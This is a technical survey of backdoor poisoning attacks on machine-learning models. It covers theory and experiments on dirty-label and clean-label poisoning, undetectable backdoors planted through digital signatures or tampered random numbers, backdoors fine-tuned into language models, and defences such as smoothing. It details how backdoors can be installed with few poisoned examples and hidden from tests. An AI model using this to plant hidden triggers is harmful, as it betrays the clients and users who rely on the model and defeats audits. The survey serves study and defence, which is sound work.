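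Suppose the watermark is *hidden*, meaning that the clean classifier doesn't respond to it. Let Δ be its length in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations between features, and let S be the distance from each class mean to the boundary of the best clean classifier, in the same unit. For a linear learner and a small poison fraction, the attack success rate is approximately

Φ( −S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · e/(e + 2) ), where e = ρΔ².

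The learner's weight in the watermark's direction is at first proportional to ρΔ, where ρ is the poison fraction and Δ is the watermark's length. Watermarking an input moves it by Δ in that direction, so its score changes in proportion to ρΔ². If the poison fraction is 100 times smaller, the watermark must therefore be 10 times as long to change the score by the same amount.

For S = 2, the best clean classifier is 97.7% accurate. The linear learner needs Δ ≈ 23 for a 90% success rate when ρ is 1%, and Δ ≈ 232 when ρ is 0.01%. The ideal learner in the two-dimensional example needs only 4.6 and 5.8 standard deviations, respectively. The linear attack's success rate also has a ceiling, 99.4% here, no matter how long the watermark is.

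Seddik and Seddik then add one squared feature to the model, (u·x)², where the direction u responds as strongly as possible to the watermark. The score of a watermarked input then changes in proportion to ρΔ⁴, so a poison fraction 100 times smaller needs a watermark only about 3.2 times as long. The ceiling stays the same. In both cases, clean accuracy changes by order ρ², which is likely too small to notice at 1% poison.

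The choice of u assumes that training has already found the watermark. To check this, Seddik and Seddik trained u together with the other parameters by gradient descent, and its overlap with the watermark reached 60–95% of the maximum. They then compared networks whose internal features stay fixed during training with networks that learn their features, on synthetic data, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. At every poison fraction tested, the networks that learned features needed a weaker watermark to reach target success rates of 60% and 90%.

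These formulas do not include the training set size or give the number of poisoned examples needed, because the learner sees the whole distribution. Seddik and Seddik describe their result as consistent with experiments in which a nearly constant number of poisoned documents sufficed for language models of very different sizes, but the formulas do not imply a constant number. For a watermark of fixed length, keeping ρΔ⁴ constant requires a constant poison fraction, so the number of poisoned documents has to grow with the training set.

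### A network trained by gradient descent

Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, follow the training of a specific network step by step. An input consists of P patches, each a vector with d coordinates, and has a label y of +1 or −1:

- One patch contains y · u, where u is one of K perpendicular *feature vectors* of length 1, each equally likely.
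- Another patch contains Gaussian noise whose typical length is σ_ξ.
- The remaining background patches contain weaker noise.

The attacker takes examples from outside the target class, replaces a background patch with a fixed vector v perpendicular to every feature vector, and changes the label to the target class. The patch with the feature stays in place, so the true label doesn't change and the new label is wrong.

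Each of the network's C filters takes its inner product with every patch and passes the result through a function that is cubic near zero and linear further out. The network adds the results and outputs the sign of the sum. Gradient descent on the logistic loss trains the filters, which start from small random values of size σ₀.

#### A race between the feature and the watermark

Let g be a filter's inner product with v. The slope of the cubic function is proportional to g², so early in training each step raises g by an amount proportional to ρ‖v‖²g², where ρ is the poison fraction. This means that 1/g falls at a constant rate, and the time until the filter responds strongly is proportional to 1/(ρ‖v‖²g₀), where g₀ is the starting value. A longer watermark also gives a larger starting value, of order σ₀‖v‖. The learning times are therefore in proportion to

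- 1/(ρ‖v‖³) for the watermark,
- K for each feature, since a feature appears in only one of every K examples.

With ten features, 1% of the examples poisoned, and a watermark three times as long as a feature vector, the network learns the watermark in about 0.37 of the time it needs to learn the features. If the watermark is only as long as a feature vector, the network needs ten times as much time to learn the watermark as to learn the features. More features make the attack easier because each feature appears in fewer examples.

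A watermarked input still contains the feature of its true class, so the attack works only if the network responds more strongly to the watermark than to that feature. Because poisoned examples have the wrong labels, the network fits them only once this is true, and until then the loss on each one keeps strengthening the response to the watermark.

#### What the theorem guarantees

Li and Liu prove that, after enough training steps, the network fits the whole poisoned training set, and its clean accuracy and attack success rate are both at least

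1 − O( nP²KC / poly(d) ).

They also prove that the same network trained on clean data has an attack success rate close to zero, so the poison creates the backdoor. The main condition on the poison is that ρK‖v‖² grows without limit as d grows. The poison fraction may shrink to zero, but then the number of features or the length of the watermark has to grow.

The poison count must grow without limit as σ₀ shrinks to zero, although one of the listed conditions allows any count above a constant. The condition on ρ requires the count to be far above n/(K‖v‖²). Other conditions make n/K at least of order 1/σ₀³ and ‖v‖² far below 1/σ₀², so the count must be far above 1/σ₀.

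The theorem guarantees little at realistic sizes. It does not specify the degree of the polynomial in d, so the formula gives no success rate for a particular network. It also requires nP²K to be far below √d. Even with 2,000 images, four patches and a single feature, each patch would need more than a billion coordinates if the unspecified constant is 1, whereas a whole MNIST image has 784 pixels.

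#### The poison count in the experiments

In experiments on CIFAR-10 with a square patch and 5% poison, Li and Liu found that the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean ones during the first five epochs (passes over the data).

On MNIST, they varied the training set from 2,000 to 10,000 images and the poison fraction from 1% to 10%. Clean accuracy stayed above 99% throughout. They report that larger training sets need a lower poison fraction and take this as support for their theory. Converting the fractions into counts gives a clearer picture:

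| Training images | Success with 80 poisoned | Success with 160 poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| 4,000 | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| 8,000 | 7.0% | 98.9% |

For the larger training sets, the attack starts to work between 80 and 160 poisoned images. With 10,000 training images, 100 poisoned ones give a success rate of 79%. This seems closer to the fixed poison count in Manoj and Blum's theorems than to Li and Liu's condition, which concerns the poison fraction for a given watermark and number of features. Clean data even seem to help the attacker, since 160 poisoned images fail among 2,000 but succeed among 4,000. If each epoch consists of many small training steps, this could be because a larger training set means more steps in the same number of epochs.

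How fast the network learns the backdoor also depends less on the poison fraction than the formula for the early phase of training predicts. With 10,000 images, the attack success rate stayed above 95% from about epoch 18 with 2% poison and from about epoch 9 with 10%. Five times as much poison halved the time, whereas the formula would divide it by five.

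## Attacks that leave every label correct

Manoj and Blum's dirty-label proof fails when every poisoned example is correctly labeled, because ERM may then return the true labeler h*, which does not use the watermark. A guarantee needs further assumptions, such as that the learner selects some perfectly fitting classifiers over others, or that the poisoned examples are hard to recognize from their ordinary features.

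### An example with a minimum-norm learner

Suppose each input has two coordinates. The sign of the first gives the true label, and the second is the strength of the watermark, which is zero in clean data. The learner returns the shortest weight vector (a, b) that gives every training example a functional margin of at least 1, as a hard-margin support vector machine does. The clean points are (1, 0), labeled +, and (−1, 0), labeled −. Both points require a ≥ 1, so the learner returns (1, 0).

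Suppose the attacker adds the correctly labelled point (1, 1). This point adds the constraint a + b ≥ 1, which the weights (1, 0) already satisfy. The learner therefore returns the same weights as before, so there is no backdoor. Adding more copies of the point or using a stronger watermark would not change this.

Now suppose the attacker weakens the ordinary feature and adds (0.2, 1) instead. The label + is still correct, but the weights (1, 0) give this point a score of only 0.2. The learner could reach a score of 1 by raising the first weight to 5, but using the watermark keeps the weight vector shorter. The weights (1, 0.8) satisfy all three requirements with a length of only 1.28.

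A negative input with watermark strength s is the point (−1, s), and its score is now −1 + 0.8s. At strength 1 the score is −0.2, so the classifier still labels the input correctly. At strength 1.5 the score is 0.2, so the classifier assigns the target label.

The attack needs both the weakened feature and a learner that favors short weights. Plain ERM could return (1, 0), which gives (0.2, 1) the correct sign. A learner that limits the length of its weights to 1 would find no fit.

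If the poisoned point is (u, 1) with u below 1, the learner returns (1, 1 − u), and the attack works when the watermark's strength is above 1/(1 − u). A correctly labelled point has a positive u, so the attacker always needs a stronger watermark at test time than in training. If u were −0.2, a watermark of strength 1 would be enough, but the poisoned point's true label would then be negative.

The poisoned point must also be weaker than every clean positive. If the clean data included (0.2, 0) with the label +, the learner would need a first weight of 5 anyway, and the weights (5, 0) would fit the poisoned point too. An attacker who can alter existing examples could exploit this by watermarking that weak point, which leaves only the two original clean points. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, study how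 to choose examples for attacks on text classifiers. They note that researchers generally consider clean-label attacks harder because a text from the target class already fits its label.

### Weakening the features of images

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) introduced the idea of weakening ordinary features in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. They first showed that wrong labels make an attack easy to detect. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and applied it to a CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned with wrong labels. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, which a person could recognize as mislabelled. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends different defences against clean-label attacks, such as auditing a network's internal representations.

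Simply adding a watermark to images of the target class did not work. Even with 1,250 poisoned images, a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. Turner and colleagues therefore made the images harder to classify before adding the watermark, in one of two ways:

- They used a generative adversarial network, which produces realistic images, to blend an image partway towards another class.
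- They added an *adversarial perturbation*, a small change calculated to make a separately trained classifier get the image wrong.

Both changes were kept small enough for the original label to look right. The perturbations had a Euclidean length of at most 300, on pixel values from 0 to 255. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an image, a perturbation of that length changes each value by about 5.

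With 75 perturbed images, or 0.15% of the training set, the success rate exceeded 50% for half of the target classes. A dirty-label attack was already very effective with the same number of images, so keeping the labels correct still weakened the attack.

The training loss supports the explanation that the network relies on the watermark. The loss on the poisoned images was no higher than on clean ones, but it stayed high throughout training when Turner and colleagues removed the watermark from the same images.

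Adversarial perturbations worked better than blending, especially when the changes were large. Turner and colleagues suggest that blended images are blurry and have few clear features, so the network can fit them with only a weak response to the watermark. A perturbed image contains features of a wrong class, which the watermark has to outweigh. In the two-dimensional example, blending corresponds to u near zero and a perturbation to negative u. The perturbed image's label can still be correct because a person and a network may rely on different features.

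A fainter watermark required more poisoned images. When it changed pixel values by only 16, an attack on the class "dog" failed with 75 poisoned images but worked with 300. The attacker could compensate by using the full-strength watermark at test time, as in the example. This raised the success rate to nearly 100% for all classes where the faint watermark had a rate above 20%.

Random crops and flips during training made a watermark in one corner almost useless. When the watermark was copied to all four corners, the crops and flips increased the attack's success rate. Turner and colleagues conjecture that this augmentation makes the ordinary task harder, which encourages the network to rely on the watermark.

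### A bound on the clean error

*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves generalization bounds for neural networks on clean and watermarked inputs. The attacker watermarks a share α of the target-class training examples. If the target class makes up a share c of the data, the poison fraction is ρ = αc. With ten equal classes, watermarking 10% of one class gives a poison fraction of 1%.

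For N training examples, K classes and networks of width W and depth D, the first theorem states that, with high probability,

clean error ≤ (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) · (training error) + O( √(KW²D²/N)/(1 − α) ),

apart from a smaller term for the failure probability. The proof sets the poisoned examples aside. The attacker hasn't touched the other classes or the remaining share 1 − α of the target class, so ordinary generalization bounds apply to both.

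The factor in front of the training error is 4 even without poison, because the proof attributes all training errors to each of the two groups and allows each group to be only half its expected size. A more careful count would bring the factor close to 1/(1 − α). But the growth as α approaches 1 is real, because the learner then has almost no clean examples of the target class. When Turner and colleagues poisoned the whole class, the network misclassified every clean test image of that class.

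The bound is of little use for networks of practical size. With 50,000 images, ten classes, and a network of width 100 and depth 10, the square root is about 14, but an error rate can't exceed 1.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) builds on this theorem by replacing the training error with ξ + 2g, where ξ is the error of a surrogate network and g is the largest gap between its outputs and the victim's. If α is 10%, ξ is 1% and g is 0.05, the bound is already 46% before adding the sampling terms. The bound also covers only clean inputs, so it doesn't show that the backdoor works.

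### A bound on watermarked inputs

The second theorem of Yu and colleagues compares a network F trained on the poisoned data with a network G trained on clean data. Let F_t(x) and G_t(x) be the probabilities that they give the target label. The watermark P(x) may differ from one input to the next, and the patch function is x + P(x). The theorem has three conditions:

1. G rarely recognizes watermarked images of the target class. On average over that class, G_t(x + P(x)) is at most ε.
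2. The watermarks are similar across classes. Any set of watermarks is at most λ times as likely for inputs from other classes as for inputs from the target class.
3. The difference F_t − G_t is nearly the same for the watermark alone, P(x), as for the watermarked input, x + P(x). On average, the two values are at most τ apart.

If the watermark is the same for every input, λ is 1. The explicit version of the bound in the appendix then becomes

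error on watermarked inputs ≤ 4L/ρ + 2ε + (2 + 2/c)τ + sampling terms,

where L is the average cross-entropy loss on the training set, which penalizes low probabilities for the correct labels.

The proof carries a fact about the target class over to the other classes:

- Low training loss means that F_t is close to 1 on watermarked target-class images.
- G_t is close to 0 there by condition 1, so F_t − G_t is close to 1.
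- By condition 3, the difference is also close to 1 on the watermarks alone.
- By condition 2, this remains true for the watermarks of inputs from other classes.
- Using condition 3 again, the difference is close to 1 on watermarked inputs from those classes. Since G_t can't be negative, F_t must be close to 1.

Condition 1 removes the original obstacle. If G already recognized the watermarked images, F could equal G and fit everything without a backdoor. The two-dimensional example satisfies condition 3 exactly, with scores in place of probabilities. Its clean weights are (1, 0) and its poisoned weights are (1, 0.8), so the two scores differ by 0.8 times the watermark strength, whatever the value of the ordinary feature.

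#### Why the bound divides by the poison fraction

As in the bound of Wang and colleagues, the factor 1/ρ allows for the possibility that all of the loss comes from the poisoned examples. At a poison fraction of 1%, L must be below 0.00025 to keep the term 4L/ρ under 10%.

The division by ρ appears when Yu and colleagues replace the average loss on the poisoned examples with the average over all examples. Before that step, the sampling terms depend on the poison count Nρ. If the learner fits the poisoned examples equally well in a larger training set, the attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples but not a fixed fraction of the data, as in the dirty-label proof.

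#### The assumption about what the network learns

Condition 3 is hard for the attacker to guarantee because it concerns a network that the victim has yet to train. Yu and colleagues argue that it holds if the watermark is a *shortcut*. A watermark is a shortcut if adding it to the images the attacker poisons allows a linear function to separate them from the other training images, which no linear function could do before.

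A linear function that separates the poisoned images from the clean ones must depend on the watermark. The two groups were not linearly separable before the attacker added the watermarks, so at least one image chosen for poisoning must have scored like a clean one. The watermark must have changed that image's score. If the watermarks are all similar, they change every image's score by a similar amount.

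Yu and colleagues prove this for linear functions with unit-length weights and assume that F_t − G_t behaves similarly for neural networks. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumed preference for simple features, much as the two-dimensional example depends on a preference for short weights.

### The watermark these conditions suggest

Yu and colleagues combine two kinds of noise. To satisfy condition 1, they cover most of the image with an adversarial perturbation computed against a network trained on clean data. In the upper left corner, they add a shortcut that looks similar on every image. Turner and colleagues add the adversarial perturbation only to training images, but here it is part of the watermark, so it also weakens the features of the input's true class at test time.

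It is doubtful that this watermark satisfies condition 2, because the perturbation covers most of the image and differs from one image to the next, so λ could be very large. The experiments include measures for conditions 1 and 3 but not for λ.

On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training images (10% of the target class) and changed each pixel value by at most 16/255 of the full range. The attack success rate was 90–93% on three network architectures, and clean accuracy fell by one or two percentage points. When they poisoned 0.6% of the images, the success rate was 86%. On CIFAR-100, poisoning 0.8% of the images gave a success rate of 92%, but that is 400 of the 500 images in the target class. Clean accuracy fell from 76% to 72%.

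They also compared the combined watermark with simpler ones at a poison fraction of 1%. In the table, a high loss for the clean network indicates that condition 1 holds, and a low shortcut loss supports condition 3. Both losses are for the limit of 16/255.

| Watermark | Loss of clean network | Shortcut loss | Success at 16/255 | Success at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same random noise on every image | 2.40 | 0.014 | 12% | 99% |
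| Same adversarial perturbation on every image | 2.92 | 0.002 | 51% | 92% |
| Separate adversarial perturbation for each image | 8.92 | 1.27 | 22% | 80% |
| Shortcut alone | 1.19 | 0.0001 | 30% | 93% |
| Combined watermark | 6.53 | 0.001 | 93% | 99% |

At 16/255, the combination works far better than either of its parts, as the theory suggests, but at 32/255 random noise works just as well. The stronger noise raises the clean network's loss to 6.28, so it disrupts ordinary features without any calculation by the attacker.

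Six defences, including adversarial training and fine-tuning on clean data, reduced the attack's success rate to 12–40%. The lowest possible rate was about 10%, because Yu and colleagues also counted test images that already belonged to the target class. Versions of the attack adapted to four of the defences achieved 34–66%.

### A checkerboard that leaves ordinary features intact

*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher success rates with far fewer poisoned images, without weakening the ordinary features. Its watermark alternately lightens and darkens neighbouring pixels by a small amount.

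They derive the pattern by maximizing δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, where δ is the watermark and Σ is the covariance matrix of clean images. This is the squared length of the watermark in standard deviations, the same quantity that governs success in the Gaussian models. The attacker doesn't know Σ, so Yang and colleagues assume that neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. For a pattern with the value g_i between −1 and 1 at pixel i, the quantity to maximize becomes

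A · Σ (g_i − g_j)² + B · Σ g_i²,

where A and B are positive constants and the first sum covers neighbouring pairs. Each squared difference is at most 4 and each g_i² is at most 1. A checkerboard reaches all these limits at once, and only its reverse does the same.

This proves that the checkerboard is the most distinctive pattern under the assumed model of images, but not that a network will associate it with the target label, which Yang and colleagues leave to experiments. They compared their attack with earlier ones at equal poison counts, limiting pixel changes to 16/255 on IN-100 (100 classes of ImageNet photographs) and 10/255 on the other datasets, including CelebA-8 (celebrity faces in eight classes).

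| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of target class | Turner and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 10.2% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 0.2% | 8.0% | 96.4% |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 0.04% | 6.1% | 47.8% | 100% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 40% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 83.8% |

Networks trained on clean data gave the target label to at most 5.2% of images with the checkerboard, so the poisoning caused the effect. The comparison puts Turner and colleagues' attack at a disadvantage, since it originally used a clearly visible watermark in training.

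On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 74% of the time with a single poisoned image, or 96% if the attacker made the checkerboard 1.5 times as strong at test time. It was weaker on transformers trained from scratch, where 20 poisoned images gave success rates of 50% on one and 36% on another. On IN-100, the success rate rose from 59% with 460 poisoned images to 84% with 520.

In the two-dimensional example, a watermark on ordinary target-class inputs has no effect, because examples that already have a margin of 1 do not change the learned classifier. The same data can produce a backdoor with a different learner, such as a linear classifier that starts with zero weights and takes one step of gradient descent on the logistic loss. After training on the two clean points and the correctly labelled point (1, q), its weights are proportional to (3, q). The watermarked negative (−1, q) then has a score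 proportional to q² − 3, so the classifier labels it positive when the watermark strength q exceeds about 1.73.

With n clean points of this kind, the watermark strength must exceed √(n + 1), so a more distinctive watermark can make up for a smaller poison fraction. This may partly explain why the checkerboard works, but a single gradient step is a crude model of how a deep network trains.

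## Backdoors planted by whoever trains the model

An attacker who only supplies data depends on a learner that someone else runs. But many organizations pay another company to train their classifiers, and a dishonest company can build in a backdoor directly. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back, but the company may keep a secret *key* that lets it slightly alter any application so that the classifier approves it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such a backdoor can escape every polynomial-time test.

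### What "undetectable" means

Their definition of a backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains a classifier and produces a key. The other uses the key to turn an input x into an input x′ that is within a fixed distance γ of x and gets the opposite label. The attack must work on every input in a given set, whereas Manoj and Blum's Problem 2 allows a share ε_adv of failures. The definition doesn't involve the true labeler, so we must again assume separately that x′ has the same true label as x.

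A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm may output "backdoored" slightly more often for one than for the other, but the difference must be *negligible*, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c as the security parameter n grows. In the *black-box* version, the detector can only submit inputs and observe the labels. In the *white-box* version, it receives the full description of the classifier, including all the weights. In both versions, the backdoored classifier must be about as accurate as an honest one, because otherwise a detector could tell them apart by measuring accuracy.

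### A watermark that is a digital signature

A digital signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently forge a signature, even after seeing many valid ones. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues divide each input into its content w, one bit y that encodes a label, and n bits σ. Given any classifier h, the backdoored classifier h̃ works as follows:

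- If σ is a valid signature of (w, y), h̃ returns the label encoded by y.
- Otherwise, h̃ returns h(w, y, σ).

The watermark changes at most n + 1 bits, and it differs between inputs because the signature depends on the content.

This backdoor is black-box undetectable for every training procedure if secure signatures exist (Theorem 5.4). They exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The proof is that h̃ and h differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so a detector that found a difference would have forged a signature. Even someone who can read the whole classifier can't efficiently find such an input, but they may recognize the signature check, so the theorem doesn't give white-box undetectability.

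The backdoor is also *non-replicable*, which means seeing watermarked inputs doesn't help anyone else create new ones. A fixed watermark η doesn't have this property, since subtracting an input from its watermarked version reveals η.

Adversarial training, which exposed the poison in Manoj and Blum's experiments, relies on a search for the worst watermark. Here no efficient search can find a signature, so if h is robust, the classifier will seem robust in any such test, even though the attacker can change the label it gives to any input.

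The client might try to remove the backdoor by training the network further. Theorem 5.7 shows that an attacker can prevent this by combining three copies of the network in a majority vote. Changing a single weight affects at most one vote, so every gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged. But this protection is easy to spot, because the client will notice that training has no effect.

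### Tampering only with the random numbers

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also construct a white-box undetectable backdoor for *random Fourier features*, a method of training networks with one hidden layer. The hidden layer computes m features of the input x,

φ_i(x) = cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)),

where g_i is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and b_i is uniform between 0 and 1. Training fits only the weights w_i in the score Σ w_i φ_i(x), whose sign is the label.

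The attacker runs this algorithm faithfully on the client's data but draws the vectors g_i from a different distribution. For a secret vector k, each inner product ⟨g_i, k⟩ is extremely close to half an odd number. If the product is 3.5, for example, adding k to an input increases the angle in the cosine by 7π, so φ_i(x + k) = −φ_i(x). All the features change sign, which reverses the score and the label.

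Theorem 6.3 states that no efficient detector can recognize this backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data. It assumes that at least one of two problems about short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard even for quantum computers. A detector that recognized the backdoor could tell the attacker's vectors from ordinary Gaussian ones, which earlier work had shown to be as hard as those lattice problems. The theorem also assumes that no input has a score too close to zero, because the backdoor reverses the features only approximately.

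A client could therefore get proof that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data and still receive a backdoored classifier. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, which the client could supply.

The watermark vector k has d^(1/c) nonzero coordinates and length 2d^(1/(2c)), where d is the number of input coordinates and the attacker can choose any whole number c. With d = 10,000 and c = 2, the watermark changes 100 coordinates and has length 20. The underlying lattice problem also has only 100 dimensions, so changing fewer coordinates makes the secret easier to find. The theorem describes what happens as d grows and doesn't establish whether 100 dimensions are enough to keep the secret hidden.

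In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) object that someone without the key can efficiently do better than the attacker. The feature formula suggests why. In an honest network, the features of two inputs at distance r have correlation exp(−2π²r²), which is below 1% at r = 0.5. A random shift of that length therefore gives an almost unrelated score, and a few attempts will probably change the label. By comparison, the secret vector k has a length of at least 2.

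#### Extensions to other networks

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a direction with few nonzero coordinates along which the data have unusually high variance. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box results cover only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), a later construction covers arbitrary networks by converting them into Boolean circuits, but it needs a form of program obfuscation that is still impractical.

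Bogdanov and colleagues prove that an attacker can choose the first-layer matrix of a deep network so that adding a secret vector z to any input barely changes the network's output. The result holds when the first layer is a fixed Gaussian matrix that compresses n numbers into m, the other layers roughly preserve distances, and the inputs are integers in a bounded range.

Unlike the others, this backdoor keeps the classifier's label the same when z is added, so it causes an error only if adding z changes the true label. However much computing power a detector has, its advantage is at most of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. With n = 10,000 and m = 100 this is about 0.1, so the theorem doesn't rule out a detector that does noticeably better than chance.

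### Why poisoned labels can't provide the same protection

The signature and random-feature backdoors don't require mislabeled examples, an unused direction, or spare capacity in the client's class of classifiers. However, the attacker must control the training or its random numbers, and the proofs that the backdoors are undetectable rely on a cryptographic assumption.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko shows that an attacker who can only poison labels can't make the rule for recognizing watermarked inputs cryptographically hard to reconstruct. Let V(x) be 1 if x carries the watermark and 0 otherwise. An attack is *poisoning-based* if V affects training only through the labels of randomly drawn inputs, so the network's design, initial weights and random numbers must not depend on V. The attacker may choose the distribution of the inputs, but the backdoor must work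 on that same distribution.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Run the attacker's training procedure on m random inputs x labeled with V(x).
2. Let h(x) be 1 if the resulting model's backdoor activates on x, and 0 otherwise.
3. If the backdoor misses a share ε₁ of watermarked inputs and activates on a share ε₀ of the others, h makes exactly the same errors as an approximation of V. Its overall error is at most the larger of ε₁ and ε₀.

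Installing the backdoor therefore amounts to learning V. A defender with m labeled inputs of their own can run the same procedure and get a rule with the same error guarantee. An efficient poisoning attack can install the backdoor only if some efficient algorithm can learn V.

A secret key doesn't change this result, because the defender can read a key that is part of the input, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels. The result doesn't contradict the cryptographic constructions, which insert the rule through the random numbers or by changing the model directly. It also doesn't cover attacks that calculate the training inputs to suit a secret rule.

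In some cases the defender needs far fewer examples than the attacker. For a linear classifier with a watermark η perpendicular to the data, a defender who knows the data subspace can recover η from a single watermarked input by subtracting the input's projection onto that subspace.

#### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested the result on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker fine-tuned each model to answer watermarked inputs with a fixed sentence. The defender fine-tuned the same base model to detect whether an input was watermarked, using as many labeled examples as the attacker.

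In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. An input counted as watermarked if the sum of its numbers, multiplied by secret weights and taken modulo 1,024, was at least 512. Under the easy rule, only one number had a nonzero weight, while under the hard rule all 16 weights were random. The table gives the range of accuracy over the four models. Watermarked and other inputs count equally, so guessing gives 50%.

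| Watermarked training examples | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% | 49–51% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% | 48–51% | 49–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% | 49–52% | 50–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With 10,000 examples under the hard rule, the attacker's models reached 82–87% accuracy on their own training data, so they had memorized examples without learning the rule. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, so the experiment shows only that fine-tuning fails on this rule, and other efficient methods might succeed.

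The second experiment used ordinary text, which counted as watermarked if it contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 95% accuracy. The attacker's median was either equal to the defender's or one step lower on a scale from 30 to 10,000. Each step is roughly a factor of three, so the defender may sometimes have needed considerably more data.

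Kaneko also applied the method to three published attacks, with 10,000 watermarked examples and results averaged over the four models:

| Type of watermark | Attack success rate | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 84% | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 76% | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 89% | 90% | 88% |

#### Where the defender's examples come from

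The main limitation is that the defender must already have representative watermarked inputs and know which ones they are. An attacker can make this difficult by using the watermark rarely. For a classifier, having the poisoned training set isn't enough, because ordinary examples also have the target label. A defender who could identify the poisoned examples could just delete them.

Kaneko tested one way around this in the second experiment. Piccolo, an existing method, searched the backdoored model for likely secret strings, and the defender labeled inputs according to whether the model's backdoor activated. With one or two strings, these labels worked as well as the true ones. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about one step more data. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The search therefore works for simple rules, but the theorem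 does not guarantee that a defender can find suitable examples.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender who has no watermarked inputs can still try to make any backdoor harmless. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyze *smoothing*, which averages a model's output over random shifts of the input. Suppose outputs lie between −1 and 1, inputs are uniform over a region of d-dimensional space, and each coordinate of the shift has standard deviation σ. Then, for any backdoor, a watermark of length r changes the averaged output by at most e√2 · r/σ. Smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error, where L is the maximum rate at which the true output changes with the input.

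These bounds protect only against very small watermarks. If the inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1 and the true output ranges from −1 to 1, L√d is at least 2. To keep the bound on the added error below 0.1, σ must then be at most 0.025. With that much smoothing, the theorem limits the change in output to 0.5 only for watermarks shorter than about 0.003.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that an attacker can defeat smoothing by corrupting the model's output on all inputs near a chosen input. Their method queries the model at random points, where the model is usually right because it is accurate on average.

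#### Numerical outputs

Suppose the true output is close to a linear function and the inputs are uniform over a convex region. To estimate the true output at an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a line through x* and extrapolates from the model's outputs there. If the points are 4 and 5 units from x* on the same side and the outputs are 12 and 14, the estimate at x* is 4. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median, so a few corrupted outputs do no harm. Each point, taken alone, must be uniform over the region so that the attacker can't predict which points the defender will use for x*.

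Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the outputs in the example were 12.1 and 13.9, the estimate would be 4.9 instead of 4. In n dimensions, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs to guarantee an error of at most δ on every input, apart from a negligible chance of failure. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the method needs no labeled data, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes on the order of n examples. A version for polynomials of degree D magnifies errors by a factor on the order of (nD²)^D.

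#### Yes-or-no labels

For classifiers, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume that inputs are strings of n values, each +1 or −1, and that all strings are equally likely. Any function of such strings is a weighted sum of *parities*, which are products of some of the values. The true labels must be close to a function whose nonzero weights all have a size of at least τ. The defender then proceeds as follows:

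1. Query the suspect classifier to find the parities that have a large weight in it.
2. Estimate the weights of these parities from fresh, correctly labeled examples.
3. Use the sign of the new weighted sum as the classifier.

If the suspect classifier errs on at most a (τ/12)² fraction of inputs, its weights differ from the true ones by at most τ/3. The parities with nonzero true weights can then be distinguished from the rest, so the first step almost always finds the same list, with or without a backdoor. The defender can check the classifier's accuracy on a random sample, and so has to trust only the assumption about the data.

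For example, suppose that an e-mail is spam exactly when it has a link and an unknown sender. The true function has four parities, each with a weight of size 1/2, so the suspect filter may err on at most about 0.17% of inputs. The new filter uses only those two values, so a digital signature hidden in the others no longer has any effect, even though no efficient black-box test could have detected the backdoor.

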